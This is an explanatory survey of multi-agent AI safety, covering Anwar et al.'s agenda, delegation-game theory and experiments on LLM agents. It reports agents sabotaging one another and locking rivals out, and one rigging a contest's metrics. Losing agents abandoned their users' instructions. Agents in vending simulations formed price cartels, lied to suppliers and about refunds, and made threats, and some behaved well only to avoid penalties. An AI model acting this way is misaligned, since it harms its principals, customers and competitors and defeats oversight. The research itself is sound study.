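# Multi-agent safety is not assured by single-agent safety: the challenge set out by Anwar et al.

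## The claim, and why well-aligned agents can still produce bad outcomes

Multi-agent safety concerns what happens when several AI systems, often acting for different people or organisations, interact and affect one another's results. Most AI safety research has dealt with the simpler case of one system instructed by one person. In *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) argued that success in the simpler case does not carry over to settings with several systems. Their paper is a research agenda that lists 18 problems, along with more than 200 open questions, that researchers would need to solve before anyone could vouch for the safety and alignment of large language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

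Usman Anwar of the University of Cambridge led the work, with 41 coauthors. Section 2.6 covers multi-agent safety in about four pages. It focuses on LLM agents, which are language models set up to pursue a task by taking actions such as running code or sending messages. The section cites several works by coauthors who study cooperation between AI systems, including Lewis Hammond and Jakob Foerster of the University of Oxford. Hammond and Oliver Sourbut, another Oxford coauthor, wrote the proof behind the section's central claim.

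The claim depends on the meanings of "aligned", "safe" and "assurance". Anwar and colleagues call a system aligned when it is trying to behave as some human intends, and for simplicity they take that human to be the developer. An aligned system can still fail for lack of ability. A system is safe to the extent that it is unlikely to contribute to unplanned, undesirable harm, which depends on how people deploy it as well as on how it works inside. Assurance is any way of providing evidence that a system is safe or aligned, from behavioural tests to an explanation of its internal processing.

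Anwar and colleagues claim that the alignment and safety of individual agents are "insufficient for assuring desirable outcomes" once several agents interact, and that multi-agent safety will take deliberate effort. They mean that evidence about each agent on its own doesn't establish how well the agents will do together, not that groups of aligned agents will go wrong. "Single-agent safety" here has to mean safety judged with the agent on its own, because an agent likely to contribute to a collective disaster would not count as safe under their broad definition.

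The five subsections cover the unclear effect of single-agent training on how agents interact, correlated failures that may occur when many agents share a model, abilities that emerge only in groups, collusion, and doubts about whether earlier research on multi-agent reinforcement learning (training several agents by reward while they interact) carries over. The section ends with nine research questions, numbered 54 to 62.

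### Two agents that serve their principals perfectly

The argument comes from game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A strategy that is best for an agent considered alone can leave everyone worse off when others also choose strategically. Arms races and overfishing are familiar examples.

Two agents, A and B, each act for a different principal, meaning the person or organisation the agent represents. Each agent can cooperate or defect. The table gives the benefit to A's principal first and to B's principal second.

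| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 99, 99 | 0, 100 |
| A defects | 100, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 100 for its principal by defecting and 99 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better by one point whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both defect and each principal ends up with 1. This outcome is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of choices where no agent can gain by changing its own choice alone. Game theorists call this a social dilemma because each party does best by acting selfishly, yet all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. This version is the Prisoner's Dilemma.

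The average benefit falls from 99 to 1. Each principal's payoff can range from 0 to 100, so the loss is 98% of the possible range. Each agent would still appear faultless if examined alone, because it ranks outcomes exactly as its principal does and always picks the better option.

Anwar and colleagues define alignment by the developer's intent, but the example depends on each agent being faithful to its own principal. If one developer built both agents and intended them to secure the best joint result, an agent that defected would be misaligned under that definition. The example applies when developers intend each agent to serve its own user or client, including when rival developers do so independently.

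### What the theory of delegation games adds

Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, built a general theory of such cases. A delegation game pairs each principal with one agent, which makes all of the principal's decisions. It has two payoff tables, one for the agents' preferences and one for the principals'. In their running example, two self-driving cars choose between a motorway, worth 6 to either car, and a beach road, worth 2, with a congestion penalty if both pick the same road. A problem of control can arise when a car takes the motorway although its passenger prefers the beach, and a problem of cooperation can arise when both cars follow their passengers' wishes and jam the same road.

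Four measures distinguish these problems. Individual alignment measures how closely an agent's preferences match its principal's. Sourbut and colleagues rescale both sets of payoffs to a common standard, then score identical preferences as 1 and exactly opposed ones as 0. Individual capability is the share of the available benefit that an agent captures, given what the others are doing. An agent that gets 70% of the way from its worst available payoff to its best scores 0.7.

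Collective alignment measures how close the agents' preferences are to those of an imaginary agent that cares only about everyone's total welfare, with stronger preferences counting for more. It reaches 1 only when all the agents rank outcomes identically. Collective capability measures how far the agents rise above the worst equilibrium toward the best outcome available to them. Sourbut and colleagues deliberately don't specify how agents achieve this, so promises, communication, norms and institutions all count.

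They prove that the four measures are independent, meaning that if you fix any three at any values, you can find a game that gives the fourth any value you choose. This is the theory's closest result to the agenda's claim about assurance. You cannot infer how well agents would cooperate from watching them only on their own, and the reverse is also true.

Lemma 2 generalises the worked example. For any positive number *x*, however small, some game with two agents and two actions has a single equilibrium in which the principals lose a fraction 1 − *x* of the possible range, even though individual alignment and capability are both perfect. The table above is the case *x* = 0.02. At *x* = 0.002, mutual cooperation yields 99.9 each and mutual defection 0.1, a loss of 99.8%. The gain from defecting also shrinks, from 1 point to 0.1, so the loss can be nearly total even when the agents gain little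 by defecting.

Lemma 4 shows that giving agents nearly identical goals may not prevent bad outcomes. The proof uses the Traveller's Dilemma, in which two players each name an amount and both receive the lower one, with a small bonus for the lower bidder and a small penalty for the higher. Both players would like the amounts to be high, but each gains by naming slightly less than the other, so the only equilibrium is the lowest bid allowed. As the number of possible bids grows, the bonus becomes trivial compared with the sums at stake, and the players' preferences become almost the same. Yet the loss approaches the whole range of possible payoffs.

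According to Proposition 3, agents with perfect individual and collective capability maximise their total welfare, as measured by their own payoffs. If each agent is also perfectly aligned with its principal, no principal could do better without another doing worse, but the principals' total welfare may still fall short of its maximum. This is because individual alignment fixes how an agent ranks outcomes, but not how much weight its preferences get relative to another agent's. If one agent's payoffs are on an inflated scale, a compromise that maximises the agents' total will favour that agent's principal. The principals' total is guaranteed to reach its maximum if the agents' relative weights also match the principals' own.

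Theorem 1 puts these sources of loss into one bound. In slightly simplified notation:

principals' loss ≤ (4K/n) Σ mᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + r[(w₀ − wε) + (1 − CC)(w⋆ − w₀)] + R

The loss is the gap between the best average welfare the principals could have had and what they got. IAᵢ is the individual alignment of agent *i*, CC is collective capability, *n* is the number of agents, and mᵢ is the strength of principal *i*'s preferences. The constant K depends on how one measures distance between preferences, and r converts the agents' units of payoff into the principals'. Agent welfare is w⋆ at its best achievable level, w₀ in the worst Nash equilibrium, and wε in the worst outcome that can arise given the agents' actual competence.

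| Term | Source of the loss | When individual alignment is perfect | In the 99-and-1 example |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4K/n) Σ mᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) | agents' preferences differ from their principals' | disappears | 0 |
| r(w₀ − wε) | agents respond poorly to one another | remains unless individual capability is also perfect | 0 |
| r(1 − CC)(w⋆ − w₀) | agents fail to cooperate | remains unless collective capability is perfect | 98 |
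| R | agents' payoffs weigh the principals unequally | remains unless the weights match or all agents share the same preferences | 0 |

Perfect individual alignment removes one of the four terms in the bound. In the example, the bound is exact, and failure to cooperate accounts for all 98 points. The term for poor responses can also be large. Sourbut and colleagues show that for any level of error, however small, there is a game that has an ideal equilibrium but where agents who err by that much can still end up close to the worst possible outcome.

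These lemmas are all existence proofs, so they establish what individual alignment cannot rule out, but not how often the bad games occur. Sourbut and colleagues address that question with a small simulation of random games, each with about ten outcomes. They generated 25 games at every setting, holding three measures at 0.9 and varying the fourth. The principals' welfare rose with every measure. Alignment mattered more than capabilities, which they attribute to the ease of coordinating in small games. The model is also simple in that principals cannot intervene after delegating, and each has exactly one agent.

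### Failure with identical goals, and a wider classification

Agents can also fail when they share a goal. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes an experiment in which two agents shared the goal of clearing a path for an emergency vehicle. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, on American driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. A separate model described each road scene to the two drivers. Pairs of unspecialised models failed in 2 of 40 simulations (5%), while the specialised pairs failed in 31 of 40 (77.5%).

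Each rule works well among drivers who share it. The experimenters set up the clash deliberately and used models that were already old, so the percentages are weak evidence about real traffic. But the result illustrates that agents can agree on a goal and still follow different conventions, and that agents meeting for the first time may have no chance to agree on one.

Hammond and colleagues call this miscoordination, a failure to cooperate despite shared goals. The other two failure modes in their report are conflict and collusion. Conflict is a failure to cooperate because goals differ, as in price wars, lawsuits and the Prisoner's Dilemma above. Collusion is cooperation that nobody outside the group wants, such as sellers jointly keeping prices high at their customers' expense.

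The classification came after the agenda and does not match its headings exactly. Collusion has its own subsection in both documents, but miscoordination and conflict have none in the agenda. The agenda discusses social dilemmas in its opening argument and again under multi-agent reinforcement learning, whose methods were meant to solve them. Its subsection on single-agent training is also relevant to miscoordination and conflict, because the skills and dispositions a model learns in training affect whether it can coordinate and whether it will compromise. Hammond and colleagues treat correlated failures and emergent group abilities as risk factors, which are conditions that can cause failure whatever the agents' goals.

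### Would aligned agents solve the problem themselves?

Theorem 1 is compatible with optimism. Collective capability measures how well agents end up cooperating, and if it rose to 1, the largest term in the example would vanish. The main objection to the agenda's claim is a prediction that this will happen because agents that are both aligned and very capable will find ways to cooperate, or will help people to.

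The dispute predates the agenda. In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, Andrew Critch (2020) urged safety researchers to work on subjects such as multi-agent learning and the theory of collective choice. Paul Christiano, whose definition of alignment Anwar et al. adopted, was among those who replied in the comments. Critch and Christiano debated the issue again in 2021 when discussing "multipolar failure", a catastrophe in a world with many powerful AI systems and none in overall control.

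The first argument against Critch is that anyone with a capable, aligned system can use it to design cooperative ones, so aligning one system with one person comes first and solves much of the rest. The second is that aligned systems would warn their principals of ruinous conflicts, giving governments strong reason to seek a deal. Few governments are strong enough to impose one, which makes bargaining easier.

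The objectors add that many stories of multi-agent disaster implicitly depend on misaligned agents. Suppose an automated chief executive keeps its board happy with each decision while the company drifts toward something the board would hate. The objectors see this as a plain failure of alignment that better alignment would fix. They concede, though, that an aligned system is not automatically good at bargaining.

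Critch's side tells the same story differently. The board itself ordered less frequent check-ins because rivals were moving faster. Every other board did the same, and each wished the others would stop. On this view, alignment is a matter of degree, and companies let it slip by choice, under competitive pressure that none of them can remove alone. The disagreement is partly about what to call the failure, but the substantive question is whether extra research effort does more good when it goes to aligning individual systems or to helping companies and states strike bargains.

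Stefan Torges (2021), in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, rejected the delegation argument. He argued that aligning AI systems does not sufficiently address the risk of a catastrophic breakdown in bargaining between them, and that people cannot safely leave that problem for the systems to solve. Hammond and colleagues accept that AI could help to settle disputes by searching a larger space of compromises, monitoring agreements or mediating. But the selfish incentives behind a conflict also give people a reason to adopt AI to gain an edge. They add that systems able to overcome human cooperation problems may face harder ones of their own, just as adults can stop children from fighting and still fight each other.

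The objection is strongest for miscoordination. Agents that share a goal have no reason to mislead one another, so better communication should prevent most of it, and Hammond and colleagues expect these failures to become rarer as general abilities improve. They do not expect the same of conflict or collusion, which greater ability may make worse. The Prisoner's Dilemma suggests why, since a more capable agent facing the same payoffs still gains a point by defecting. It would choose differently if it could make a binding agreement, or if it had reason to expect its partner's choice to follow its own. Sourbut and colleagues remark that agents with better means of cooperating would not be facing a true Prisoner's Dilemma.

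Future agents may well acquire such means, but people are already deploying agents without them. Hammond and colleagues noted in early 2025 that groups of AI agents were already trading million-dollar assets. Whether these agents cooperate depends on the skills and dispositions they gained in training, and experimenters can measure both.

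## How models trained alone behave toward other agents

A language model learns mostly by predicting text that people wrote, and its developers then adjust it with a much smaller amount of further training. In their 2024 agenda, Anwar and colleagues expected little of that training to involve practice with other agents in the near future. A model's behavior toward other agents would therefore have to come from what it had learned from human writing, its instructions, and what happened during the encounter. They concluded in subsection 2.6.1 that researchers need to find out which habits and skills models already bring to these encounters.

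Anwar et al. wanted measurements of dispositions such as helpfulness, altruism, selfishness, spite, jealousy and respect for norms. They also wanted measurements of abilities, including negotiation, manipulation, making and keeping credible commitments, and theory of mind (working out what others believe and want). Some of these abilities can help or harm, since an agent that understands its partner well is better at both bargaining and deception.

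In Question 54, Anwar et al. ask how pretraining, prompts and safety training each affect how an agent behaves toward other agents. In Question 55, they ask how to measure success and failure at cooperation. They suggest adapting existing tests such as Melting Pot, a collection of game worlds for groups of learning agents, and Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They also want tests under hostile conditions, because an agent that behaves well in one context may behave badly in another.

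Their premise has since weakened. Anderson's August 2026 post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, reports that AI companies now train some models as subagents, which carry out tasks for a coordinating model. OpenAI believes this made its agents more willing to defer to one another, which helps to explain their attack on the company Hugging Face in July 2026. Anderson expects different kinds of training to cause different faults. Rewarding agents for their individual share of a team's success could teach them to claim credit for others' work, and rewarding them for beating rivals could teach them to exploit people. Some evidence already supports the last prediction.

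### Copies of one model, working against and with each other

The AI company Anthropic has tested how copies of its Claude models deal with one another. Its *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) distinguishes using another agent as a tool, which takes a request and returns a result, from dealing with it as a long-lived peer with its own goals. Agents are already good at using other agents as tools, and the experiments mostly concern how they deal with peers.

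In one experiment, three copies of the same model worked on a shared machine, and each was told to convert the same program into a different programming language. The copies started with no information about each other. Anthropic carried out 120 four-hour runs for each model. Every model soon treated the others' changes as deliberate obstruction and began to sabotage their work while protecting its own.

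Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, reached a truce in 98% of runs. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended by force, with one agent locking the others out, or never reached a settlement. In some other runs, all but one of the agents gave up.

Few people who ask for a program in a particular language would want a colleague's work sabotaged to get it, so the sabotage was partly a failure of individual alignment. But a test with only one agent on the machine would not have revealed it. The experiment is therefore good evidence for the agenda's claim that single-agent safety does not assure multi-agent safety, even though the agents were not perfectly aligned.

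The 98% figure also makes Mythos 5 look gentler than it was. In some runs, one copy first won by force and only later reversed its actions. In several others, the copies agreed to a contest to see which version of the program performed best. The agent working in Rust, a language known for speed, looked for performance measures that would seem neutral to the others but favour Rust. The losers accepted the result and dropped their users' instructions. If the copies had been working for three real clients, two of those clients would have lost what they had asked for, and no one would have consulted them.

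In a second experiment, Anthropic gave groups of 10 to 80 agents the common goal of building a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours, with a shared forum and code repository. It compared five models, measuring how many proposed changes made it into the finished program and how much agents worked on the same files. In groups of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents proposed 876 changes and Opus 4.6 agents proposed 980, but they completed few of them because the changes often clashed and the agents then abandoned them.

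Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview (an earlier Mythos model) got most of their changes accepted, but largely by avoiding one another's files. Only Sonnet 5 both shared files and completed most of its changes. All the games were bad, so this finding is about how the agents worked together, not what they achieved. It also illustrates a problem for question 55, because a benchmark that counted only accepted changes would have scored agents that avoided one another as good cooperators.

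The third experiment tested whether agents pool what they know. Groups of four agents discussed two options, such as two job candidates or two investments, and then voted for one. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option, while the facts favouring the better option were each known to only one agent. Over 400 trials per model, a majority of Mythos 5 agents chose the better option about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

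For most models, groups that discussed the problem were right less than half the time, which is worse than chance. The single-agent results confirm that the agents had the reasoning skill to solve it. But they either didn't mention information that only they had, or didn't insist on it when the group seemed to have reached a consensus. Human groups often make the same mistake.

Making agents more willing to believe one another would not be a safe fix, because an agent sometimes has to take a lone dissenter seriously and sometimes has to disbelieve a lone liar. In a related test, an agent chose routes using reports from four sources, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, accuracy fell to 62% for the Sonnet models but stayed near 85% for Mythos 5.

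### Does the problem shrink as models improve?

Anthropic concluded that neither greater intelligence nor individual alignment naturally produces coordination, although Mythos 5's results could reasonably suggest otherwise. Mythos 5 made peace most often, pooled facts best and was hardest to fool. Anthropic's main evidence for its conclusion is that Mythos-class models often locked out their rivals before making peace, and could do so faster than weaker models. It also reported that every model it tested understood in the abstract that sources have their own interests and that a consensus can be wrong, but did not tend to act on this unless reminded.

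The evidence supports a narrower conclusion than Anthropic's. Ability and cooperativeness do not always go together, as the game-building test showed, but they often improved together across these experiments. The tests also used copies of Anthropic's own models, so they are weak evidence of how models from different companies would treat each other. And the agents' tasks allowed a truce, which is harder to reach in a true social dilemma.

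### Training for competition: Vending-Bench Arena

Vending-Bench Arena, from the testing company Andon Labs, puts models in that harder position. The models run competing vending machines at the same simulated location, and each tries to make as much money as it can in a year. Each model negotiates with suppliers, sets prices, deals with customers, and can message or trade with its competitors. Claude Opus 4.7 formed price cartels, lied about paying refunds, and used its control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices.

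Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next model, Opus 4.8, offers an explanation. Opus 4.7 had been trained in business skills and in withstanding hostile agents. Anthropic found that this training had unintentionally contributed to "misaligned behavior including dishonesty" and removed it for Opus 4.8. The new model behaved better but made less money, partly because it fell for more scams and negotiated worse deals.

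Anderson goes further and overstates the case by attributing the lies, cartels, threats and unpaid refunds to this training and saying they disappeared once Anthropic removed it. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often, and frequently threatened a price war against competitors that undercut the agreed price. Opus 4.6 had also behaved much like Opus 4.7, so the training cannot fully explain the behavior unless Opus 4.6 received some of it too.

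Removing the training made performance substantially worse. Opus 4.8 sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7, including more than $9,000 in one run for a "membership". Opus 4.7 talked suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted. Part of the decline came from Opus 4.8's highest reasoning setting, at which it wrote so much that it had to compress its memory more than twice as often. It did much better at a lower setting, though still worse than Opus 4.7.

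Later models show no steady trend. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* described a return to deceptive negotiation in June 2026. Fable 5 was the only one of three competing models to initiate price-fixing, and it planned to make a rival dependent on it for supplies. Opus 5 then proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that by September Opus 5's successor, Opus 5.5, had considered and rejected collusion about thirty times and never taken part, though it still lied to suppliers and refused refunds. To avoid mistaking bad memory for dishonesty, the testers counted a false statement as a lie only if the model could see the true figure or its reasoning showed that it had made the number up.

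Honesty appears compatible with success. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged $15,515 in the solo version of the game, against $9,235 for Opus 5.5, and Andon Labs never saw Astra lie. The cheaper GPT-6 Sol won three of four Arena games without colluding, but it lied to suppliers and kept goods it had not paid for. Refusing to join a cartel and dealing honestly with a supplier seem to be separate habits, and training can improve one without the other.

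It is uncertain how well any of this predicts behaviour in real commerce. Opus 4.8 often recognised that it was in a simulation, and it justified one cartel partly by arguing that the game allowed such messages. When it declined to collude, it seemed to do so to avoid a penalty, whereas the earlier Sonnet 4.5 had cited ethics. An agent that behaves well to avoid a penalty may stop doing so when it concludes that nobody is checking.

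### Remedies from multi-agent reinforcement learning

Penalties are one of several remedies for social dilemmas that researchers worked out long before language models became agents. In subsection 2.6.5, Anwar and colleagues ask whether those remedies still work when the agents are language models and, in question 62, how to adapt them. The earlier Prisoner's Dilemma illustrates what each remedy is supposed to do. In that game, players score 99 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector scores 100.

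Payments between agents can make cooperation the better choice whatever the other agent does. Suppose each agent commits in advance to pay the other 2 points if the other cooperates. If both cooperate, the payments cancel out and each still gets 99. An agent that defects against a cooperator gets only 100 − 2 = 98. An agent that cooperates with a defector gets 0 + 2 = 2, more than the 1 it would get by defecting.

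A binding contract does the same by fining defectors. Both agents gain by signing one if the fine is more than 1 point and someone can collect it. If agents meet repeatedly, reputation works without anyone collecting a fine. Suppose each agent refuses ever to cooperate again with a partner that has defected. A defector then gains 1 point now but loses 98 in every later round, so cooperating is worthwhile whenever the chance of another round exceeds 1 in 99.

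Built-in social motives change the agent rather than the game. An agent that values each point for its partner at slightly more than 1/99 of a point for itself will always cooperate here. A dislike of inequality is less reliable. It can stop an agent from exploiting a cooperator, but mutual defection gives both agents the same payoff, so two wary agents may keep defecting.

In opponent shaping, which Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018, a learner influences how its partner learns. An ordinary learner adjusts its strategy θ₁ to increase its payoff V₁(θ₁, θ₂), treating its partner's strategy θ₂ as fixed. Foerster's learner adjusts θ₁ to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ is the change its partner is about to make by learning. Since that change depends partly on θ₁, the learner can teach its partner to cooperate. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, pairs of these learners learned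 to reciprocate cooperation, while pairs of ordinary learners did not.

Anwar and colleagues gave three reasons why such results may not transfer:

- Traditional learning agents have an explicit objective, to which a designer can add a payment or a fine. Language models do not. Developers can encourage them through prompts and further training, but habits from pretraining also affect what they do, and groups of them may settle into different patterns.
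- Language models share many of the cognitive biases of the people who wrote their training data, so they may not respond to incentives as a payoff maximiser would.
- The older training methods need a great deal of practice and scale poorly to very large models.

The third reason matters most for opponent shaping and for social motives instilled by training. It matters less for contracts, payments and reputation, which act on an agent's surroundings and don't require retraining it. Subagent training also suggests that companies can now train models to work together despite their size, although getting a subagent to obey a coordinator is easier than getting rivals to cooperate. The first two reasons remain serious for every remedy that relies on incentives.

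*Large Language Models Miss the Multi-agent Mark* (La Malfa, La Malfa et al., 2025), a NeurIPS position paper, argues that many "multi-agent" systems built from language models lack autonomy, social interaction and a structured environment. Its complaint is partly that newcomers borrow the vocabulary of multi-agent research and then revisit problems the field has already addressed. If one model hands out tasks and the others return answers, no agent has a separate interest to protect, so success in such a system does not show that a remedy for social dilemmas works. Anthropic's conflicting orders and the rival vending machines come closer to the real problem.

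The agenda cited early experiments by Yocum and colleagues in which some of the older mechanisms made language-model agents more cooperative. Newer experiments have mixed results. Mythos 5's contest worked as a commitment that the agents had negotiated themselves, and every side honoured it. Opus 4.8's worry about punishment suggests that penalties can influence a language model even without an explicit payoff function. But in Vending-Bench Arena, the cartel used the threat of punishment to keep prices high, and in Anthropic's repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, agents that could talk to one another still all defected at the same time.

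Reputation is also hard to establish among agents because it requires a lasting identity, and people can copy an agent or repurpose it at will. A threat never to cooperate again has little effect on an agent that can return under another name. Anthropic also notes that agents have no colleagues who remember them and no courts to appeal to.

The easiest way to give a model a social motive is to write one into its prompt, but the results are discouraging. In the game-building test, assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference. Fukui (2026), in *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, tested ethical instructions more directly in 1,584 simulations. In groups of ten agents conversing in English, giving more of them these instructions reduced an index of harmful group behaviour by 1.84 standard deviations, but in Japanese it increased the index by 0.77. Across 16 languages,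 the instructions helped in eight and had no effect or did harm in the rest.

Fukui then told agents to think as individuals, but conformity stayed above 84%. The models were small or already dated. The benefit in English appeared in all three model families, while the reversal in Japanese depended on the model. A developer who tested the prompt only in English would not have seen the reversal.

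## Shared errors and collusion among similar agents

Pretraining a large model costs so much that many agents run on the same few models or close relatives of them. Anwar and colleagues call this foundationality and warn in subsection 2.6.2 that it may cause correlated failures, in which many agents make the same error at once. For example, a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training) often works on several models.

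Suppose ten agents check the same payment, and each has a 5% chance of missing a fraud. If their errors are independent, all ten miss it about once in ten trillion cases (0.05¹⁰), and a majority misses it about three times in a million. If the agents are identical and always respond the same way to the same input, all ten miss it in 5% of cases, so nine of the checks add nothing. Testing one agent alone would show the same 5% miss rate in both cases.

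### Copies that think alike

Anthropic found that copies of its models often made the same choices. In an early version of its game-building test, 18 of 30 agents chose the same name, "mvp-game-loop", for their branch of the code. In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked each agent in a group to build something impressive, over half chose one of two kinds of program. Agents with similar projects failed in similar ways, even though they could talk to one another.

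Such conformity does more damage when agents share a resource. In another experiment, agents managed queues of jobs on a system with limited bandwidth and had no other way to coordinate. They flooded it with programs that asked for a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million job requests, or about one in 20,000. Asking often is a reasonable tactic for one agent on a quiet system, but it fails when every agent does it. The agents in Anthropic's repeated Prisoner's Dilemma defected simultaneously because they, too, had all settled on one strategy.

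Anthropic expects agents in the world to vary more than this, because they will have different backgrounds and won't all be Claude. It still expects them to act much more alike than people would in the same situation. It suggests that a central forum where agents agree on rules might help, depending on the agents' instructions and how readily the underlying model collaborates.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

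Buying models from different companies gives only partial protection against shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Across 71 models, the average was 60%, compared with 33% for random choices among the wrong answers. Across another 349 models, on questions that mostly had ten options, it was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they had different makers and designs.

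Flawed questions could explain some of this agreement, since two good models may both give the right answer to a question and be marked wrong because the answer key is wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) raises this possibility for its own results, along with shared biases from pretraining. It compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 hard science questions. All four got six of them wrong. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model gave the same wrong answer, they gave it with high confidence. The sample is too small to show how much of the overlap is due to chance.

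The overlap also varies greatly between pairs of models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when at least one of them is wrong. The rate ranged from 2.1% to 46.5% across its four example pairs. A second supplier may therefore help a great deal or hardly at all, and a buyer would have to measure the overlap to know.

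Kim and colleagues also simulated how correlated judgements would affect job applicants. Each of 20 firms interviewed its top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms had ranked people at random, about 0.3% would have received no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank them, about 20% received none. Good judges should agree about weak candidates, so not all of that exclusion is an error. But an applicant whom the models misjudge in the same way has few other places to apply.

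### Making agents diverse, or using their similarity

In question 57, Anwar and colleagues ask how to make agents more robust to correlated failures. They suggest giving each agent a different personality or set of ethical principles, or using quality-diversity training, which fine-tunes models to produce answers that are both good and varied. The evidence on prompting is discouraging. Wu and colleagues, cited by Kim and colleagues, found that changing a model's prompts and the randomness of its output did not restore diversity. Conformity also stayed high when Fukui instructed agents to think as individuals. Anwar and colleagues leave open whether quality-diversity training would do better.

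Question 56 concerns another possible effect of foundationality, which is that similar agents may find it easier to cooperate. Take the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, with 99 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 100 and 0 when only one defects. Suppose an agent assigns probability *p* to its partner making the same choice as it does. Its expected payoff is then 99*p* from cooperating and *p* + 100(1 − *p*) from defecting. Cooperating is better when *p* exceeds about 50.5%, and two copies of one model could easily believe that it does. Decision theorists dispute whether this is a sound reason to cooperate, since neither agent's choice causes the other's. Anthropic's simultaneous defectors show that similar agents can also converge on the bad outcome.

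### When cooperation becomes collusion

Agents that can predict one another can also keep prices high together. In subsection 2.6.4, Anwar and colleagues say that cooperation becomes undesirable when it harms people outside the group or undermines competition that benefits society. Bertrand competition, a simple pricing game from economics, shows how this happens.

Suppose two sellers can each buy a product wholesale for 10 a unit, and 100 customers will each pay up to 20 for one. Customers buy from the cheaper seller, or split evenly if the prices are equal. If both sellers charge 20, each sells 50 units and earns 500. If one cuts its price to 19, it sells 100 and earns 900, while the other earns nothing. The other then has a reason to charge 18, and the undercutting continues until the price is barely above 10 and profits almost disappear.

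When sellers compete repeatedly, one that undercuts gains 400 once but loses about 500 in every later round if its rival responds with a price war. If δ is the chance of another round, keeping the price at 20 brings an expected 500/(1 − δ), which exceeds the 900 from undercutting when δ is above 44%. With five sellers, each earns only 200 at the high price, so δ must exceed 78%. High prices can therefore last without any agreement, though less easily with more sellers. Economists call this tacit collusion, and it is largely legal because competition law generally requires an agreement.

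Anthropic ran a game of this kind with three to eight agents, each told to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and explicitly agreed on minimum prices by round 3. In the first round, one agent said that a price war would hurt everyone's margins and offered to divide up the market. When the agents could not communicate directly, they matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public board of listings.

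Anthropic counts the silent matching as collusion too. But identical sellers in fierce competition would also end up at the same price, so what matters is how far that price was above 10, which Anthropic does not report. The agreed minimum prices are much clearer evidence of collusion.

### From pricing algorithms to language models

Economists were studying this problem before language models could run a shop. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) reviews the history. In 2020, Calvano and colleagues showed that simple programs learning by trial and error could reach high prices without communicating. The programs punished a rival that cut its price, then returned to the high price. Other researchers objected that such results can arise because the programs stop exploring too early. In real markets, Assad and colleagues found that margins at German petrol stations rose when both stations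 in a local pair adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. In 2024, Fish and colleagues found that GPT-4 agents told to maximise long-run profit also quickly reached high prices.

Most of these experiments used identical sellers. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the sellers to see which differences mattered. They used versions of the open model DeepSeek-R1 in a market where a cheaper seller attracts more customers, but not all.

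| Sellers | Average price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two identical, focused on long-run profit | 22% |
| One focused on long-run profit, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with less access to market data | 7% |
| Two different sizes of model | 21% |
| Three identical | 36% |
| Four identical | 11% |
| Five identical | 3% |

Differences in goals and information lowered the high prices much more than a difference in model size did. When the models differed in size, the larger one set a price and the smaller one learned to follow it. The results were less reassuring with GPT-5-mini, a more capable model. Two identical sellers charged 57% above the competitive price, and limiting one seller's data only reduced this to 42%.

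Lee tested whether mixing models from different companies would reduce collusion. Four sellers used cheap models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek in 11 combinations, with 20 runs of each. Lee's index is 0 when sellers earn the competitive profit and 1 when they earn as much as a monopoly. All-Claude markets averaged 0.79 and all-Gemini markets 0.72, while markets with two of each reached 0.92. Markets with one model from each company averaged only 0.02, but across all the combinations mixing made no significant difference. A regulator who only required sellers to use different suppliers could therefore increase collusion.

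How a firm sets up its agent also affects prices. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found in *How language model agents reshape price competition* that agents that saw a full history of their rivals' prices could keep prices high even when the cheapest seller took the whole market. Agents that received only summaries of their own results moved toward competitive prices. In a separate comparison, hiding rivals' prices and summarising the history lowered prices more than any other single change.

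### The Colosseum audit

Collusion can also occur within a team that is supposed to share a goal. In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied teams that divided up software tasks, scheduled meetings or managed hospital patients and supplies. They gave two members a private channel, without telling them to collude, and compared the results with runs that had only a public channel.

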